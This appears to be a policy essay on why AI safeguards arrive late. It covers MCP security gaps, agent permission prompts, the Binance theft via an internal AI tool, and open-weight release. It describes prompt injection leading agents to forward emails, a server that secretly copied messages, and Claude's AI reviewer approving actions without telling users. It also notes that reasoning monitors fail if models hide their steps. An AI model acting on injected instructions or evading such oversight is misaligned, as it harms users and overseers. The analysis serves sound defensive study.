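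Incident reporting exists in a weak form. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI incidents and hazards, so it omits whatever reporters don't hear about, including accidents that almost happened. Companies also have reason to keep quiet, because their admissions can be used against them. Florida's lawyers, for example, quoted OpenAI's admission about the flattering model. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk, but the public would learn less.

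### What agents lacked at launch

An agent needs connections to email, files, bank accounts or other software before it can act. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a common format, but MCP reduces that to 110 because each application and each tool needs only one.

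MCP launched without a standard way for an agent to prove that it had permission to use a tool, and without compulsory review of servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an earlier system of chatbot plugins already had a store that vetted them centrally, whereas people usually install MCP servers straight from wherever the author has published the code. The lack of central review let anyone publish a server without asking a company's permission, which helped MCP spread.

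The products built on such connections were also poorly documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240 items. Only four agents had public safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The researchers did not test the products, so some undocumented safeguards may exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

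The same mistake can have different effects in a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot that misreads an email gives a wrong answer, while an agent might forward the email to a stranger. An attacker can cause this by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

### What developers have added

MCP's developers began adding protections within months of its launch. The table uses the official change lists for the March, June and November revisions (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

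| Revision | Lag since launch | Main safety changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 4 months | A framework for authorisation, and labels that show whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it |
| June 2025 | 7 months | Protection against malicious servers obtaining access tokens, and a page of security advice |
| November 2025 | 12 months | A way for an agent to request further permissions only when it needs them |

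These lags are short compared with Twitter's seven years without a report button. But the authorisation framework was optional, and many people who adopted it made mistakes. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites tests of servers that used the framework, in which 96.6% had a flaw in how applications registered with them. Some flaws let attackers intercept authorisation codes. The November revision introduced a different registration method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

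Large gaps remained in 2026. *AgentRFC* (March 2026) found that MCP did not require implementations to record an agent's actions, get the user's consent before sensitive ones, or cancel the agent's credentials when a session ended. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that an agent that logs in to a server gets access to every tool on it. An agent that needs to read a calendar may therefore also be able to delete it. Each tool keeps its own log, so an investigator may have to combine several logs to connect a user's request with what the agent did.

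A dispute in April 2026 shows how hard such gaps are to close. OX Security reported that MCP software starts a local server by running whatever command is in a settings file, without checking it, so an attacker who can change the file can run any program. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but it would have broken every existing local server until its author published the necessary details. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings file is trustworthy and that application developers should add their own safeguards. This position is defensible because an attacker who can edit the file may already have considerable access to the computer, but it leaves the work to thousands of developers with different levels of skill.

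Agent products usually protect users by asking for approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five such products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four often asked for approval. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission for this in its ordinary chat mode. Claude's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action without telling the user. In one test, Claude created an email draft this way. The draft was harmless, but users couldn't turn the reviewer off without blocking the tool. Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a computer, didn't let users withdraw access to a folder during a session. The companies update these products often, so some details may have changed.

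Frequent prompts can also fail because people stop reading them. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a day and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If it asks for approval every time, the user gets 50 prompts a day and sees a dangerous one about every 20 days. If it asks only about the riskiest 5%, such as payments and deletions, and these include the dangerous action, the user gets two or three prompts a day and one in 50 is dangerous. The second design gives people more reason to read each prompt, but it requires a reliable way to sort actions by risk.

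Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that might handle permissions better. Twelve enforce their rules with ordinary software or the user's own decisions, which hidden instructions can't manipulate as they might an AI reviewer. But none of the twelve both requires little effort from the user and has rules precise enough to analyze mathematically. Better permissions therefore still need some research, but logs and a working way to withdraw access do not.

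The web's security took much longer to improve. HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, became a standard in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default in 2017. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it finally spread because a free service made the necessary certificates easier to get, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on federal websites. Similar steps for agents would be free software that scans MCP servers, a default warning before an agent connects to an unverified one, and purchasing rules that require verification.

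Large customers and governments are in the best position to set such rules, which is why the forecast is that businesses will get full logs first. The US standards institute NIST has begun an initiative on agents, and *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) lists guidance from the National Security Agency on using MCP securely. Control of MCP is concentrated. Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over it, and the foundation that now hosts it gives a board seat to each of its eight top-paying members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These companies could promote a stricter standard quickly, but they would bear part of the cost.

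### The Binance theft as a trigger

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that began in June. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement gave the hackers access to two engineers' computers, and they used a third engineer's computer to take the money. On 20 October, they had also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more computers.

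Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told the newspaper that the AI tool was the only new element. The other steps, including reusing stolen credentials and exploiting an overly broad permission, needed no AI. If that is right, better safeguards for the tool might have slowed the hackers without stopping them. But an alert about unusual use of the tool on 20 October would have given Binance nine days to react.

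Since the theft, Binance has rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). On 28 November its co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company would tighten staff access to sensitive information after loosening some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. Binance also invited three outside companies to audit its security. Yi He's admission is the best evidence that the theft has triggered an AI-related safeguard, though it comes from a single minor outlet.

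The effect on other companies is less clear. Kitson (2026), in *Crypto exchanges call for swift security measures after Binance hack*, reported that other exchanges were strengthening their security and wanted to share more information about threats. In South Korea, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, used the theft to argue that companies should give agents narrow permissions, record their actions and be able to cut them off immediately. No major agent product or connection standard is known to have changed because of the theft. But only five weeks have passed since it happened, and Apple took seven months to add its contacts prompt after the Path scandal.

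Binance's product for customers, Agent OS, would be a good test. It launched in August and lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. It had no built-in limit on losses, according to *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Customers who know about the option can give the agent a separate subaccount with a limit, so that someone who puts $500 in it can lose no more than that. The changes announced on 28 November concerned Binance's staff and did not affect Agent OS.

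The theft is an imperfect trigger for consumer protections, because its immediate victim was a company and AI played a small part. Michael and Roesner cite press reports of incidents with clearer victims. In one, Meta's agent gave out a user's home address without permission, and a buyer came to the house. In another, hackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts.

Segal also noticed that reporting an incident can require people to admit something they could be punished for. For example, an engineer who runs a suspicious file during a job interview can't report it without admitting to looking for another job. Companies could promise in advance not to punish people who make such reports, which would take almost no money or effort.

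### When it may be too late to add a safeguard

All the forecasts assume that a company can add the safeguard after the harm appears. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer can publish a safer version but can't change or recall existing copies. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 for all users in June 2026 because the model ran on computers it controlled.

A new version may be enough to reduce accidental harm, since most people will eventually switch to it. It does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone who wants the old version can keep it. The developer's best chance to prevent misuse is before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. After that, protection depends on others, such as websites that host the model or platforms where people post what it produces.

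Platforms may also struggle, because their main defence against child abuse images relies on recognising copies. This worked well when several hundred thousand known images circulated repeatedly. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes a day in 2023 when a single viral meme caused a million reports to the US clearing house for such material. Software handled the reports by grouping the copies, which it could not do with a million different AI-generated images.

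Openness also has benefits that a later safeguard could remove. Researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, users can keep their data on their own computers, and nobody can secretly restrict a copy they already have. Before release, the developer has to decide whether these benefits outweigh the risk of a mistake it can't undo.

Some harms are irreversible whatever kind of model causes them. PayPal could learn from fraud because it survived its early losses, but a safeguard added after a death cannot help the person who died. Waiting for evidence is particularly dangerous with rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and even at 5% a year the chance is 60%. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the risk was acceptable.

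A safeguard can also disappear. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which lets people or software check it for signs of deception or misuse. This check would stop working if later models solved hard problems without writing out the steps, or left out the revealing ones.

An agent's action log would only partly substitute for readable reasoning. It might show that the agent forwarded an email, for example, but not whether the agent was following the user's request or an instruction hidden in a web page. If developers come to rely on models with unreadable reasoning, they could have to replace those models to restore this safeguard.

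### How far the comparison with the web holds

Two differences from the early social networks could help some AI safeguards arrive sooner. First, AI companies can change a central model for all its users at once. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within three days, while an improvement to web security had to reach millions of separately run sites. Second, if courts decide that Section 230 does not protect a chatbot's own words, AI companies will pay for more of the harm they cause.

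Fast updates are only a partial advantage with agents. Anthropic can update Claude in a day, but it can't update the servers that other people write for it. One unofficial server for sending email worked as expected for 15 versions, then began secretly copying messages to an outsider. But many attacks on agents work by fooling the model, so a model that is harder to fool can make even a badly built server safer.

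MCP has been adopted much faster than the early internet was. It had more than 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, about 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to connect a similar number of computers. If both had grown steadily, a safeguard added after one year would have had to reach 56,000 existing servers on MCP but only 3,500 computers on the internet. Both figures are probably too high because growth usually speeds up, but the comparison shows why a delay of a few months matters more for AI.

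The harms may also be larger, because an agent can act on many accounts at once and a capable model can help with attacks that few people could carry out alone. Kelley and colleagues consulted 43 trust and safety experts, who expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first and AI to strengthen defenders too later on. People invited to discuss threats may be more worried than average, but these experts came from five fields, including child safety and scams, and largely agreed on this sequence.

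The history of web platforms is a better guide to which AI safeguards will come late than to how late they will be, because companies' incentives have changed less than the speed of the technology has.

### Gradual release, prior approval and slow adoption

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. The best argument for it is that tests miss things. OpenAI's tests did not measure flattery, and PayPal's founders had never heard of chargebacks. The internet's history also supports the approach. In the 1980s, international standards bodies tried to specify a complete set of network protocols, called OSI, before anyone had working versions. The engineers behind the rival TCP/IP protocols tested theirs in use and revised them. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP,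 as Bucknall and colleagues recount.

The same history also shows the drawbacks of that approach. TCP/IP's designers worked among a small group of academics who trusted one another, and gave security little priority. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled over 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected, and similar attacks were still common in the 2000s. Learning from use works best when releases are small, harms show up quickly and someone can undo them. Utah's acne pilot meets these conditions fairly well, but a chatbot with a billion users meets them only if the company tries each change on a small group first.

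Prior approval requires a company to show that a product is safe enough before anyone uses it. Wood recommends this for features that pose a high risk to children. Under the plan Posos Devrani describes, Ofcom would approve a company's risk assessment before launch, independent testers would certify the product, and the data protection regulator would sign off new uses of children's data. The strongest reason for prior approval is that a company that pays for only a small share of the harm may otherwise find it cheaper to delay safeguards. Approval removes that option and protects careful companies from losing customers to rivals that launch sooner.

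Approval can't prevent a harm that nobody knows how to test for, such as dependence that develops over months. It would also have missed the email server that turned malicious after 15 versions, unless every update needed checking. Frequent checks would slow down corrections as well as new features, and large companies could afford them more easily than small ones. Companies might also aim only to pass. Posos Devrani criticizes the Online Safety Act on these grounds. Under the Act, a company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as having met its safety duties, which she says makes the codes "ceilings rather than floors". A certificate could have the same effect if it ended the company's responsibility for what happened next.

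These objections are strongest for ordinary features that a company can easily change, and weaker for open-weight models, control of large sums of money and dangerous biology, where a mistake may be permanent. Requiring approval only in these cases, with staged release for the rest, would gain most of the benefit of approval without making a regulator review every new feature.

Others think there will be enough time to adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that an invention affects society only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and routines. Hospitals, banks and courts have their own rules, and Utah's short list of acne creams suggests that some of them will adopt AI cautiously. Agents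 may spread more slowly than the number of MCP servers implies, because most people who use these servers are still technically skilled.

This argument is convincing for regulated professions but much less convincing for products that people can start using in a minute. Teenagers, for example, could confide in ChatGPT without reorganising anything. Slow change can also delay protection. IPv6, an improved addressing system for the internet, became a standard in 1998 but still serves only about half of users, because the first organisations to switch bore costs and gained little. Even large companies sometimes adopt the technology before the controls. Binance loosened its permissions to accommodate AI and began tightening them within the same year, after losing $6.3 billion.
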